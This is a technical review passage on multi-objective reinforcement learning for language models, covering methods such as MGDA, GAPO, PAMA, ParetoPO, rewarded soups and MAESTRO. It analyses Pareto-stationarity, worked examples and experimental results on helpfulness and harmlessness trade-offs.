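How well separate normalisation works may depend on whether small differences in a reward are meaningful or noise. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of AI agents for caregivers, points out that GDPO gives large advantages to a safety reward that rarely varies, so the reward still influences training. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, describe the opposite case, in which the model has almost mastered a reward and the remaining variation is noise. In one of their examples, GDPO magnifies random differences of 0.05 until they are comparable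 to a real difference in another reward, and the wrong response ranks highest. They propose giving more weight to whichever reward currently varies most relative to its average. This improved accuracy on tool use by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on the model and algorithm. In the same experiments, plain GDPO beat GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model but lost to it with a 3-billion-parameter one.

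Adjusting the weights may not change which reward the model optimizes either. Liu and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model often optimizes the easy one regardless of the weights. They got better results by giving the easy reward only when the hard one passes a threshold than by using larger weights, but this changes the objective. A response that earns only the easy reward now scores the same as one that earns neither, although it is better on one reward and no worse on the other, so the theorem no longer guarantees optimality on the original rewards.

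Ambadkar and colleagues found large losses from imperfect optimisation in simulated robots. Their training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, clips each update to limit how much the policy changes at once. When they applied the weights before clipping, gains on one objective offset losses on another, which cancelled up to 65% of the total size of the advantages. Some cancellation is right for a weighted sum, since an action that helps one objective as much as it hurts another should not change the total. But clipping each objective's update separately and then applying the weights produced much better policies. For a simulated humanoid, these policies dominated 2.5 times as much volume in objective space as those trained with the weights applied first. Both versions used weighted sums, so applying the weights first had left the robot well short of what weighted sums could achieve.

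## The view that training should stop when no objective can improve for free

Supporters of the second view check the trained model instead of relying on the choice of weights. They compute how a small change in the parameters would affect each objective, and keep training as long as some change would improve all the objectives at once.

### One gradient per objective

The gradient $g_i$ of $J_i(\pi_\theta)$ with respect to the model's parameters $\theta$ points in the direction in which objective $i$ rises fastest. A small step of size $\eta$ in a direction $d$ changes objective $i$ by about $\eta\, g_i \cdot d$, so the step improves every objective to first order if $g_i \cdot d$ is positive for every $i$.

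The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012, finds such a direction. It computes one gradient per objective and then solves

$$\min_{\lambda}\; \Big\| \sum_i \lambda_i g_i \Big\|^2 \quad\text{with } \lambda_i \ge 0,\; \sum_i \lambda_i = 1.$$

The weighted averages of the gradients form their convex hull, which for two gradients is the line segment between them. The solution $d^*$ is the shortest vector in the hull, and MGDA moves the parameters in that direction.

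To see why this improves every objective, start at $d^*$ and move slightly towards some gradient $g_i$. The new point is still in the hull, so it can't be shorter than $d^*$. That is only possible if $d^* \cdot (g_i - d^*) \ge 0$, which means

$$g_i \cdot d^* \ge \|d^*\|^2 \quad\text{for every } i.$$

Unless $d^*$ is zero, every objective rises.

Suppose the model has two parameters and the gradients are $(3, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Their plain average is $(1, 0)$. Following it improves the first objective at a rate of 3 but worsens the second at a rate of 1. MGDA instead gives the gradients weights of 0.3 and 0.7, which yields $d^* = (0.2, 0.4)$ and improves both objectives at a rate of 0.2. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that MGDA improves all objectives with weights strictly between 0 and 1 at the same rate.

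### Pareto-stationarity and its residual

A policy is Pareto-stationary if some weights make the combined gradient zero. The length of $d^*$ measures how far a policy is from this condition:

$$M(\theta) = \min_{\lambda}\; \Big\| \sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i \Big\|.$$

This residual is a single number that a developer can estimate for one trained model, without training any others.

Every Pareto-optimal policy is stationary, provided that the parameters can move freely and the gradients change at a rate of at most $\ell$. If the residual is positive, a step of $d^*/\ell$ raises every objective by at least $M(\theta)^2/(2\ell)$, so the policy is not Pareto-optimal and its Pareto suboptimality gap is at least that large.

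A Pareto-stationary model need not be Pareto-optimal, even in simple cases. If the gradient of one objective is zero, putting all the weight on that objective makes the weighted combination of gradients zero, whatever the other gradients are. A model trained to convergence on helpfulness alone is therefore Pareto-stationary, however harmful it is.

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) describes a stationary point as one where no objective can improve without degrading another. That describes a Pareto-optimal point, and stationarity is a weaker condition.

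### Balancing unequal gradients

MGDA slows progress on every objective when one is nearly flat, because the shortest vector in the hull is never longer than the shortest gradient. Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization (GAPO) divides each gradient by a power $p$ of its length before finding the shortest average. Li and colleagues prove that each objective then improves in proportion to the same power of its gradient's length, so objectives with more room to improve also improve faster.

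They tested GAPO on Mistral-7B with two rewards, the score from a helpfulness reward model and the negative of a harm score. They trained on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and evaluated on that dataset and HH-RLHF, using the same two scoring models as in training. "Adaptive weights" in the table is a method that adjusts the weights of the two rewards during training.

| Training method | PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, harmless | HH-RLHF: helpful, harmless |
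|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.33, 1.78 | 5.75, 5.25 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52, −11.77 | 9.44, −5.02 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21, 13.05 | −2.53, 13.07 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02, 1.83 | 7.62, 5.70 |
| Adaptive weights | 6.93, 6.08 | 12.37, 8.54 |
| MGDA | 7.34, 5.94 | 10.90, 8.22 |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | 7.48, 7.92 | 12.56, 9.82 |
| GAPO, $p = 2$ | 7.67, 6.81 | 12.87, 9.58 |

Both versions of GAPO dominate MGDA on both sets of prompts. If the averages are accurate, the MGDA model is not Pareto-optimal on these scores. Its training either stopped before reaching a stationary point or reached one that was still dominated, and the final scores are not enough to tell which. The helpfulness-only model is undominated on the first set of prompts, but GAPO dominates it on the second.

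Li and colleagues claim that GAPO converges towards a Pareto-optimal solution, but they prove only that the GAPO direction improves every objective as long as the policy is not stationary. This result applies to full gradients, whereas they computed the weights from the last layer's gradients only, to save memory. A direction that improves both objectives in the last layer may worsen one of them in the network as a whole.

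The method also has a discrepancy, because the update rule in the paper's appendix applies the weights to the original losses instead of the rescaled gradients. With two objectives and $p = 1$, the rescaled gradients have equal length, so their shortest weighted average always weights them equally. If the experiments followed the appendix's rule, GAPO with $p = 1$ was equivalent to training on an equally weighted sum of the two losses.

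### Aiming at a chosen trade-off

MGDA stops at the first stationary point it reaches, which may not be the trade-off the developer wanted. P-GAPO, a variant of GAPO, lets the developer choose weights $w_i$ and follows $\sum_i w_i\, g_i/\|g_i\|$. In experiments on Mistral-7B, P-GAPO did better than weighted-sum training at helpfulness weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8.

P-GAPO no longer guarantees that every objective improves, and with unequal weights it doesn't settle at a stationary point. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, the combined vector always has a length of at least 0.6, because the shorter part cannot cancel the longer one. At a stationary point where the two gradients are exactly opposed, the update still moves the model towards the favoured objective. The trade-off P-GAPO reaches therefore depends partly on when training ends.

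Chen and colleagues start from the weighted gradient and correct it. Their method works with losses, which training lowers, and each loss comes from people's preferences on one quality. Let $g_0$ be the gradient of the weighted loss. An earlier method, conflict-averse gradient descent, searches within a distance $c\|g_0\|$ of $g_0$ for the step that most helps the objective that would gain least. This correction can overrule the user. In a toy example with weights of 0.05 and 0.95, the correction gave the two objectives weights of 0.69 and 0.31, and it pointed partly against $g_0$. Chen and colleagues therefore cap each correction weight $p_i$ at the user's own weight:

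$$G = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde G}{\|\tilde G\|}, \qquad \tilde G = \sum_i \min(p_i, w_i)\, g_i.$$

Training then moves the parameters a small distance against $G$. In the toy example, the capped weights are 0.05 and 0.31, and the correction points in almost the same direction as $g_0$. After 100 steps, the weighted loss was 0.22 with clipping and 0.27 without. Ordinary gradient descent on the weighted loss reduced it to 0.20. None of the three results dominates another on the two separate losses.

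Chen and colleagues' convergence theorem shows that the clipped method converges towards stationary points that are also stationary for the weighted loss. The theorem also covers ordinary gradient descent, which is the same method with $c = 0$, and gives it a better constant. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the correction, so the argument for it depends on the experiments.

Chen and colleagues trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They compared their method with a plain weighted loss and with AMoPO, which adapts the weights. On summaries, where 60% of the preference pairs put quality and brevity in direct conflict, their method gave the best trade-offs in the comparison. When helpfulness and harmlessness had equal weights, the judge model GPT-5.1 chose answers from models trained with their method in 47% to 71% of comparisons,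 depending on the model and the baseline.

### Avoiding separate gradients

Finding the shortest average requires a full gradient for every objective. He and Maghsudi estimate that computing the weights for ten objectives and ten billion parameters would take about $10^{12}$ operations per step. Their method, PAMA, replaces each gradient with a single number, the advantage, which is how much better a response did on that reward than expected. PAMA sets negative advantages to zero, and the shortest average of non-negative numbers is the smallest of them, so finding it takes about one operation per objective.

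PAMA therefore reinforces a response only if it scores above the policy's average on every reward, and its smallest advantage limits how strongly. This can stop training too early. For example, a policy that gives the responses A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.4, 0.4) equally often scores 0.467 on both objectives. A is above average on helpfulness but below average on harmlessness, B is the reverse, and C is below average on both. Applied to each response separately, PAMA makes no update, although the residual is 0.027 and choosing A or B with equal probability would score higher on both objectives.

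He and Maghsudi nevertheless present a proof that PAMA converges to a stationary point. Stationarity requires one set of weights that works for all responses together, but in the example PAMA puts all the weight on harmlessness for A and on helpfulness for B. The proof also divides by a factor that is zero for whichever objective has the smallest advantage.

The experimental results are mixed. With GPT-2, a model of 125 million parameters writing film reviews, PAMA scored 2.32 for positive sentiment and 1.42 for length. Training on a weighted sum scored 1.62 and 1.23, and an approximate version of MGDA scored 1.47 and 1.19, so PAMA dominated both. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the objectives were harmlessness and length:

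| Method | Harmlessness | Length |
|---|---|---|
| PAMA | 0.44 | 3.14 |
| Weighted sum | −0.13 | 5.35 |
| Approximate MGDA | −0.28 | 9.08 |

None of these three models dominates another, and PAMA's model has the lowest length score. He and Maghsudi nevertheless conclude that only PAMA balances the two objectives.

### Ranking responses

*Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) builds dominance into the training signal instead of combining gradients. Its method, ParetoPO, trains agents that can run code or search a document collection, with one reward for a correct answer and one for using few tool calls.

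In its first stage, ParetoPO trains on a weighted sum of two rewards and multiplies the total by a factor that grows when the model's validation scores extend the set of undominated results found so far. In the published algorithm, this factor is the same for every response in a step, so the relative weights of the two rewards never change, although the paper describes this as adapting the weights. The factor also cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Removing the adaptation lowered accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark by 0.9 points, or four or five problems out of 500.

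The second stage samples eight responses to each question and ranks them. Rank 1 contains the responses that no other response in the group dominates, rank 2 contains those that only rank-1 responses dominate, and so on. Responses with a better rank always get a higher advantage, and the user's weights distinguish between responses of equal rank.

A policy can be dominated even when none of its responses dominates another. In this example, A, B and C don't dominate one another, so all three get rank 1, but policies that answer C too often are dominated. Only the user's weights distinguish C from A and B, and without them the expected update would be zero for every policy.

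Li and colleagues interpret the convergence theorem as showing convergence to Pareto-stationary points. Their condition is that moving in any direction that worsens no objective has no first-order effect on the quantity that the ranking update increases. Any policy where the expected update is zero meets this condition, even if it is not stationary for the original objectives.

In the experiments, ParetoPO often achieved higher accuracy with fewer tool calls than the methods it was compared with. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with ParetoPO solved 80.0% of MATH500 with 0.9 tool calls per problem, compared with 77.8% and 2.1 calls for a model trained on accuracy alone. On the Natural Questions benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ParetoPO answered 50.1% correctly with 0.9 searches, while the best baseline reached 44.4% with 1.0.

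Other results show why convergence isn't enough. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, ParetoPO and the rival method OTC-GRPO both solved 36.7% of the problems with 7-billion-parameter models, but OTC-GRPO used 0.7 tool calls and ParetoPO used 0.8, so OTC-GRPO dominates on that benchmark. One choice of weights for ParetoPO can also dominate another. With weights of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on tool use, the smaller model solved 78.7% of MATH500 with 1.1 calls, which is worse on both measures than the MATH500 result above with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

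### How many steps and samples

The theorems for PAMA and ParetoPO describe only what happens in the limit. Chen and colleagues also give a rate. If the gradients are exact and change smoothly, and the step size $\eta$ is small enough, the smallest residual in the first $T$ steps satisfies

$$\min_{t < T} M(\theta_t)^2 \;\le\; \frac{2 L_w(\theta_0)}{\eta\,(1 - c^2)\,T},$$

where $L_w(\theta_0)$ is the weighted loss at the start. To guarantee a residual of at most $\varepsilon$, the number of steps must grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many steps. With their loss, a model that starts as a copy of the reference model begins at $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. With $c = 0.4$, the bound is then about $1.65/(\eta\varepsilon^2)$ steps.

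Real training estimates gradients from samples, and this raises the cost. Consider ordinary gradient ascent on a fixed weighted sum, whose gradient length is never less than the residual. Suppose each sample gives an unbiased gradient estimate with variance at most $\sigma^2$, and the weighted sum starts at most $\Delta$ below its maximum. The standard argument for smooth functions shows that, for small $\varepsilon$ and a suitable step size,

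$$T = \frac{8\,\ell\,\sigma^2 \Delta}{\varepsilon^4}$$

samples are enough to bring the average squared gradient length over the run down to $\varepsilon^2$ in expectation. Halving $\varepsilon$ now takes sixteen times as many samples.

This argument doesn't directly apply to MGDA or the clipped method. Both compute their weights from the same noisy gradients they then combine, which can bias the resulting step. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover training on small batches, although they trained their models that way.

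### A dominated policy that looks stationary

The residual can be tiny even when the gap is large. Suppose a policy answers A 1% of the time, B 1% of the time, and C 98% of the time. Its expected score on each objective is $0.01 + 0.98 \times 0.4 = 0.402$. Flipping a coin between A and B gives 0.5 on both, so the gap is 0.098.

Suppose the policy is a softmax, which has one adjustable score per response and turns the scores into probabilities. With equal weights, the responses are worth $R = 0.5$, 0.5 and 0.4, and the policy's average is $\bar R = 0.402$. The gradient's entry for response $y$ is $\pi(y)\,(R(y) - \bar R)$:

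| Response | Probability | $R - \bar R$ | Gradient entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.098 | 0.00098 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.098 | 0.00098 |
| C | 0.98 | −0.002 | −0.00196 |

The gradient has a length of about 0.0024. By symmetry, no other weights make it shorter, so this length is the residual. A developer who stops training at a residual of 0.01 would accept this policy.

The gradient is small because it multiplies each response's advantage by its probability, and the better responses have large advantages but low probabilities. As the policy concentrates further on C, the residual goes to zero and the gap rises towards 0.1. The uniform policy has a residual eleven times as large but a gap of only 0.033, so ranking policies by their residuals can put them in the wrong order.

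Language models are vulnerable to this problem because training often makes them more deterministic. A model that has learned to give vague answers to risky questions may almost never produce the full answers and clear refusals it would need to learn from.

### When a small residual does rule out a better policy

Under some conditions, a small residual does imply a small gap. Let $y^*$ be the response with the highest weighted reward, using the weights that attain the residual. For a softmax policy with a separate score for each response and a single prompt, the residual is at least as large as the gradient's entry for $y^*$. The most that any policy could gain on this weighted sum is $R(y^*) - \bar R$, and the gap is no larger than that gain. Therefore

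$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{M(\theta)}{\pi(y^*)}.$$

A stationary policy of this kind is therefore at least weakly Pareto-optimal if it gives the best response a positive probability. In the near-deterministic example, the bound is $0.0024/0.01 = 0.24$, which is consistent with the true gap of 0.098 but too loose to be reassuring.

The bound is hard to use for a real language model because nobody knows the best response, and its probability may be tiny. The argument also no longer holds, because responses share parameters and making one more likely affects many others. A network can then have stationary points that are only locally optimal.

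Another reply is to keep the policy random with a KL penalty. With a uniform reference model and $\beta = 0.5$, subtracting the penalty from both objectives raises the residual at the near-deterministic policy from 0.0024 to 0.057. This pushes training away from that policy much more strongly, and if training converges to the best penalised policy, each objective rises from 0.402 to about 0.471.

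The penalty helps only if the reference model is random enough. Suppose the reference model answers C 98% of the time. With the same $\beta$, the best policy under the penalty answers C 97.6% of the time and scores 0.402 on both rewards. Its residual for the penalised objectives is zero, yet the coin flip scores almost 0.1 higher on both.

The more modest defence uses the residual only to rule out Pareto-optimality. If the residual is clearly above zero, a small step would improve every objective. If it is close to zero, the model may be optimal, or it may be a poor model in a flat region. "Close to zero" also has no fixed meaning, because the residual changes with the scale of the rewards and with how the network is parameterised.

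### Estimating the gradients from samples

The one-way test also needs reliable gradients. Reinforcement learning estimates them from sampled responses, so the estimates contain no information about responses that are never sampled. In the near-deterministic example, a group of eight samples consists entirely of C about 85% of the time. All eight rewards are then identical, so every GRPO advantage is zero and so is the estimated gradient. It takes 299 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing A at least once.

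Averaged over many batches, noise has the opposite effect on the measured length. If $\hat g$ is an unbiased estimate of a gradient $g$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g\|^2 = \|g\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g - g\|^2.$$

A model at an exactly stationary point can therefore have a positive estimated residual, and a developer who treats that estimate as exact could reject an optimal model. In the near-deterministic example, it takes about 64 responses just to bring the expected squared error down to the squared length of the true gradient. A network with billions of parameters has many more gradient entries in which noise can accumulate.

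A sounder test uses two batches. The developer computes an MGDA direction $d$ from the first batch and uses the second to estimate $g_i \cdot d$ for each objective. Because the second batch wasn't used to choose the direction, noise doesn't systematically inflate these estimates. If they are all reliably positive, the model is not stationary, and a small enough step along $d$ gives a model that dominates the current one. If they are not, the first batch may simply have produced a poor direction.

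## The view that many trade-offs should be trained and the undominated ones kept

Both views so far start with one model and one trade-off. A developer with many users may not know which trade-off to aim for, because people want different balances of helpfulness and harmlessness and can rarely express them as weights. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) argue that the developer should train a varied set of models along the frontier and let people choose among them. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) add that fixing the weights before training leaves the choice to engineers.

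Training models for many trade-offs also lets the developer check each model against the others. The developer discards every model that another one dominates. Supporters of this view treat the fact that a model remains as evidence that it is Pareto-optimal, provided that it was compared with many good candidates.

The simplest method is to do a separate weighted-sum run for each trade-off, which takes a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues used 102 GPU-hours to train a 7-billion-parameter model at eleven sets of reward weights, with only two rewards. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get many trade-offs from fewer runs.

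### Averaging the parameters of specialised models

Rewarded soups, from 2023, need only one run per reward. Rame and colleagues start every run from the same network, train each copy on a single reward, and average the resulting parameters $\theta_i$ in chosen proportions $\lambda_i$:

$$\theta(\lambda) = \sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,\; \sum_i \lambda_i = 1.$$

To choose the proportions, the developer scores several averages on validation prompts, with no further training.

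The method rests on two working hypotheses. The first is that averaging parameters does at least as well as averaging scores:

$$J_k(\theta(\lambda)) \ge \sum_i \lambda_i J_k(\theta_i) \quad\text{for every } k.$$

A developer would get the right-hand side by sending each prompt to network $i$ with probability $\lambda_i$. The second hypothesis is that the averages cover the whole Pareto frontier.

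Rame and colleagues tested both hypotheses with LLaMA-7B on two summarisation tasks. The averages lay above the straight line between the two specialised models, as the first hypothesis predicts. To test the second, they compared the averages with models trained on weighted sums, measuring the area between each set of results and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. The area was 0.367 for the averages and 0.340 for the weighted sums on news articles, and 1.176 and 1.186 respectively on Reddit posts. In their other two-reward language tasks, they compared the averages with a single weighted-sum run.

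Matching the weighted-sum runs supports the second hypothesis only if those runs were optimal. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that the true frontier is unknown, and they define it over only the policies that a shared fine-tuning procedure can reach. A better algorithm could therefore produce a model that dominates all of their soups.

They also prove that both hypotheses hold approximately if each objective is a quadratic function of the parameters and all the objectives curve along the same axes. When the curvature is identical in every direction, the result is exact. With $J_i(\theta) = c_i - \|\theta - \theta_i\|^2$,

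$$\sum_i w_i J_i(\theta) = \text{constant} - \Big\| \theta - \sum_i w_i\theta_i \Big\|^2,$$

so the average with proportions $w_i$ maximises the weighted sum.

When the objectives differ in curvature, the approximation can be poor. Suppose a network has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and the objectives are $J_1 = -a^2 - 4b^2$ and $J_2 = -4(1-a)^2 - (1-b)^2$. The specialised networks are at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and their average at (0.5, 0.5) scores −1.25 on both objectives. The first hypothesis holds, because choosing between the two networks with equal probability would score −2.5 on average on each objective. But the parameters (0.8, 0.2) score −0.8 on both, so they dominate the average. No soup dominates another in this example, so a developer who compared only soups would keep them all.

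### Why averaged parameters can miss the optimum

Shi and colleagues prove that, under a KL penalty and most penalties of the same family, the best policy for a set of weights need not be among the averages of the specialised models' parameters. The formula for $\pi_w$ averages the logarithms of those models' probabilities, apart from a normalising constant. Averaging the parameters would have the same effect if the log-probabilities depended linearly on them, but in a neural network they don't.

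For example, suppose response A has rewards (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and D has (0, 0), the reference model gives all three equal probability, and $\beta = 0.5$. The model trained on the first reward should favor A over D by log-odds of 2 and give B and D equal probability. The same should hold for the model trained on the second reward, with A and B swapped. With equal weights, the best policy favors both A and B over D by log-odds of 1.

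Now suppose the network computes these two log-odds as $a + a^2$ and $b + b^2$. The specialised models have parameters (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their equal average, (0.5, 0.5), gives log-odds of 0.75 for both, and no other average gives 1 for both. The equal average scores 0.404 on each reward, compared with 0.422 for the best policy, which also scores higher after the penalty is subtracted.

Shi and colleagues compared soups with MOD, their method of combining the specialised models' predictions token by token. With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher. The percentage means little, because reward-model scores have no natural zero. The higher total shows that the soup did not maximise the equally weighted sum, but the soup could still have been better on one of the three rewards. MOD also clearly beat the soups on trade-offs between each pair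 of qualities, which is stronger evidence against the second hypothesis. However, MOD has to run every specialised model for each token, while a soup runs as a single network.

### Training on preferences that agree

Xu and colleagues, who developed VC-Soup, try to repair the soups by changing the training data. They attribute the poor averages to preference pairs on which the rewards disagree, because training on such pairs pulls the specialised models in incompatible directions. For each pair, they compute how much higher the preferred response scores on each reward, after putting the rewards on a common scale. These differences $g_i$ give a consistency score,

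$$\mathrm{VC} = \frac{\sum_i g_i}{\sqrt{m}\,\|g\|},$$

which is 1 if the preferred response is better by the same amount on all $m$ rewards. With two rewards, differences of (1, 0.5) score 0.95 and differences of (1, −0.5) score 0.32. A threshold of 0.71 keeps almost only pairs in which the preferred response dominates the rejected one. Xu and colleagues train the specialised models on the pairs that pass and then average their parameters.

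They tested the method on LLaMA2-7B with three rewards:

| Method | Helpful | Harmless | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −0.27 | −0.52 | −3.24 |
| Plain soup | 1.28 | −1.38 | 0.68 |
| Weighted sum of losses | 1.78 | 0.46 | 2.04 |
| VC-Soup | 2.62 | 0.11 | 4.44 |

VC-Soup dominates the plain soup, but not the model trained on a weighted sum, which is more harmless.

In an experiment with two rewards, filtering the data accounted for much of the improvement. A model trained for helpfulness on filtered data scored 2.10 for helpfulness and 0.12 for harmlessness without any averaging, which dominated a plain soup's scores of 1.62 and −0.01. Averaging this model with one trained for harmlessness on filtered data raised the scores to 2.20 and 0.57. The average therefore dominated the helpfulness model, scoring higher even on helpfulness, the only goal that model was trained for.

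Stricter filtering also narrows the range of trade-offs. The harmlessness model scored 1.12 for harmlessness when trained on all the data and 0.71 when trained on filtered data. A developer who wants an unusually harmless model may no longer be able to get one with VC-Soup.

### Putting the trade-off in the prompt

A preference-conditioned model is a single network that receives the desired trade-off as an input. One early version for language models was Rewards-in-Context, from 2024, which Mukherjee and colleagues describe in detail. It adds each training response's reward scores to the prompt and teaches the model to reproduce the response. A user can then request high scores. The method turns weights into target scores by the rule

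$$f_j(w) = \begin{cases} r_j^{\max} & \text{if } w_j \ge 1/m,\\ r_j^{\min} + m\,w_j\,(r_j^{\max} - r_j^{\min}) & \text{if } w_j < 1/m. \end{cases}$$

With two rewards between 0 and 1, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 become targets of 1 and 0.4. Equal weights become targets of 1 and 1, which no response can meet if the rewards conflict.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *ParetoHqD* that this rule sets the target to the maximum for every weight above $1/m$. With three rewards, for example, the weights (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) both produce the targets (1, 1, 0.3), so two users with different preferences get the same model behaviour.

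ParetoHqD instead represents a preference as a direction from the best score on every reward towards a compromise point, $r^{\min} + w\,(r^{\max} - r^{\min})$, computed separately for each reward. Gu and colleagues collect the undominated responses in a dataset, adding layers of responses if there are too few, and fine-tune on those closest to the chosen direction. In a second stage, they fine-tune on undominated responses generated by the first-stage models. Unlike a preference-conditioned model, this method requires separate fine-tuning for each preference, though on a small dataset.

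Gu and colleagues argue that directions can reach parts of a concave frontier that weighted sums miss. But their method selects individual responses, while a policy's scores are averages over responses. With the responses A, B and C, the direction for equal weights passes through C = (0.4, 0.4), but the coin flip between A and B dominates C.

### Which trade-offs to train on

Lee and colleagues write the weights into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and use reinforcement learning on the corresponding weighted sum. During training they draw the weights from a distribution, and the average over it can be good even if the model does badly at some weights. For example, a change that gains 0.1 at 90% of the weights and loses 0.1 at the other 10% raises the average by 0.08.

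No fixed distribution worked for every pair of rewards. Drawing mostly balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness it reduced the range of trade-offs to almost nothing, and drawing mostly extreme weights restored it. The researchers' method, MAESTRO, therefore adjusts the distribution as it trains. It tries the current model at various weights, shifts the distribution towards those with the lowest weighted reward, and trains the model on weights drawn from the new distribution. The objective is

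$$\max_\theta\; \min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\big[J_w(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \cdot, w))\big],$$

where $p$ ranges over a family of distributions of weights.

MAESTRO took 9 GPU-hours to train on BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly risky prompts, compared with 19 for rewarded soups. Its weighted reward was 0.76 at the weights where it did worst, compared with 0.29 for rewarded soups and 0.02 for Rewards-in-Context at their own worst weights.

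But a low weighted reward doesn't always mean the model can improve. With A, B and C, the best attainable weighted sum is 0.9 for weights of 0.9 and 0.1 but only 0.5 for equal weights. MAESTRO would concentrate on equal weights even if the model were already optimal there. It replaces rewards with smoothed ranks when it adjusts the distribution, but the problem remains because balanced weights still tend to produce lower totals when the rewards conflict.

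A conditioned model may also respond poorly to the weights. On summaries, Lee and colleagues found that many weight settings gave results dominated by those of other settings of the same model. When they used a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO produced nearly identical summaries at every setting. In this case, the two reward models being traded off conflicted so little that even separate weighted-sum runs differed only slightly.

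### What the optimality proof assumes

Lee and colleagues give a condition under which a conditioned model is close to optimal at every trade-off. Let $V^*(w)$ be the highest weighted sum that any setting of the network's parameters attains when the prompt contains the weights $w$. The realizability condition is that a single setting $\theta^*$ satisfies

$$J_w(\pi_{\theta^*}(\cdot \mid \cdot, w)) \ge V^*(w) - \varepsilon \quad\text{for every } w.$$

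If so, $\theta^*$ also solves MAESTRO's max-min problem to within $\varepsilon$. At any fixed weights, its policy's weighted sum is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, so its Pareto suboptimality gap is at most $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon = 0$ and the weights are positive, the policy is Pareto-optimal.

The conclusion follows almost directly from the condition, which already requires near-optimal behaviour at every set of weights. The conclusion applies to $\theta^*$, which training has not been shown to find. Lee and colleagues point out that solving the max-min problem isn't enough either, because a solution may perform poorly at weights other than the worst ones.

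They suggest measuring $\varepsilon$ by comparing the conditioned model with separate models trained at each set of weights, and note that this gives only a lower bound. If a separate model scores 0.1 higher at some weights, the conditioned model is at least 0.1 short of $V^*(w)$ there. If no separate model scores higher, all the models may still be short of $V^*(w)$.

### Hypervolume

Researchers usually compare sets of models by hypervolume, which is the area or volume of objective space that a set dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. For example, if two models score (1, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.7) and the reference point is the origin, the first dominates a rectangle of area $1 \times 0.2 = 0.2$ and the second dominates one of area $0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$. The rectangles overlap in an area of $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$, so the hypervolume of the set is $0.2 + 0.42 - 0.12 = 0.5$.

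If a set of models has the largest hypervolume attainable with that number of models, every member that lies above the reference point and isn't dominated by another member is at least weakly Pareto-optimal. Otherwise, some other available model would beat that member on every reward, and replacing the member with that model would increase the hypervolume. As with weighted sums, the guarantee requires reaching the true maximum.

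The choice of reference point can reverse a comparison. A single model at (0.72, 0.72) covers 0.518 measured from the origin, more than the pair, but 2.96 measured from (−1, −1), less than the pair's 3.2. Lee and colleagues place the reference point slightly below the worst score of any method they tested, so adding one very bad method changes every hypervolume. With their reference points, MAESTRO covered 10.6 for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, compared with 8.8 for rewarded soups. On summaries it covered 1.478, almost the same as the 1.470 of Bone Soups, a later variant of rewarded soups.

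### Training on hypervolume

HaM, a method from Mukherjee and colleagues, trains several policies together to maximise their combined hypervolume. It uses one language model with five output layers, each of which acts as a separate policy. As in the calculation for two rectangles, the objective adds the volumes that single policies cover and subtracts the overlaps of pairs. It then adds back the overlaps of triples, and so on. For $K$ policies the objective has $2^K - 1$ terms, or 31 for five.

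However, HaM doesn't measure volume in expected rewards. For each reward it uses a rescaled version of

$$L_j(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{data}}\left[r_j(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

which is high when the policy gives high probability to well-rewarded responses in a dataset. The policy that maximises a weighted sum of these quantities gives each response a probability proportional to its weighted reward times its frequency in the data. If A, B and C are equally frequent and the weights are equal, it answers A and B 36% of the time each and C 29% of the time. It scores 0.471 on both rewards, so the coin flip between A and B dominates it. HaM can therefore maximise its own hypervolume exactly and still produce policies that are not Pareto-optimal for the expected rewards.

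In experiments with models of 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters, HaM dominated both Rewards-in-Context and weighted-sum training in all three comparisons of harmlessness and humour, and in one of three comparisons of harmlessness and helpfulness. These comparisons are flawed because Mukherjee and colleagues divided 200 prompts into clusters and plotted each policy's score on each cluster as a separate point. One policy's result on easy prompts can then dominate another's result on hard prompts, even if the first policy is no better on the same prompts.

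ParetoPO, the method for training tool-using agents, instead uses hypervolume to scale its weighted reward during training. Other methods reward each response for the hypervolume it adds to its group. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IB-GRPO*, object that these gains become negligible when the responses are similar. If a group already contains a response at (0.5, 0.5), another at (0.51, 0.49) adds only 0.0049. A dominated response adds zero, whether it is slightly or much worse than the responses that dominate it.

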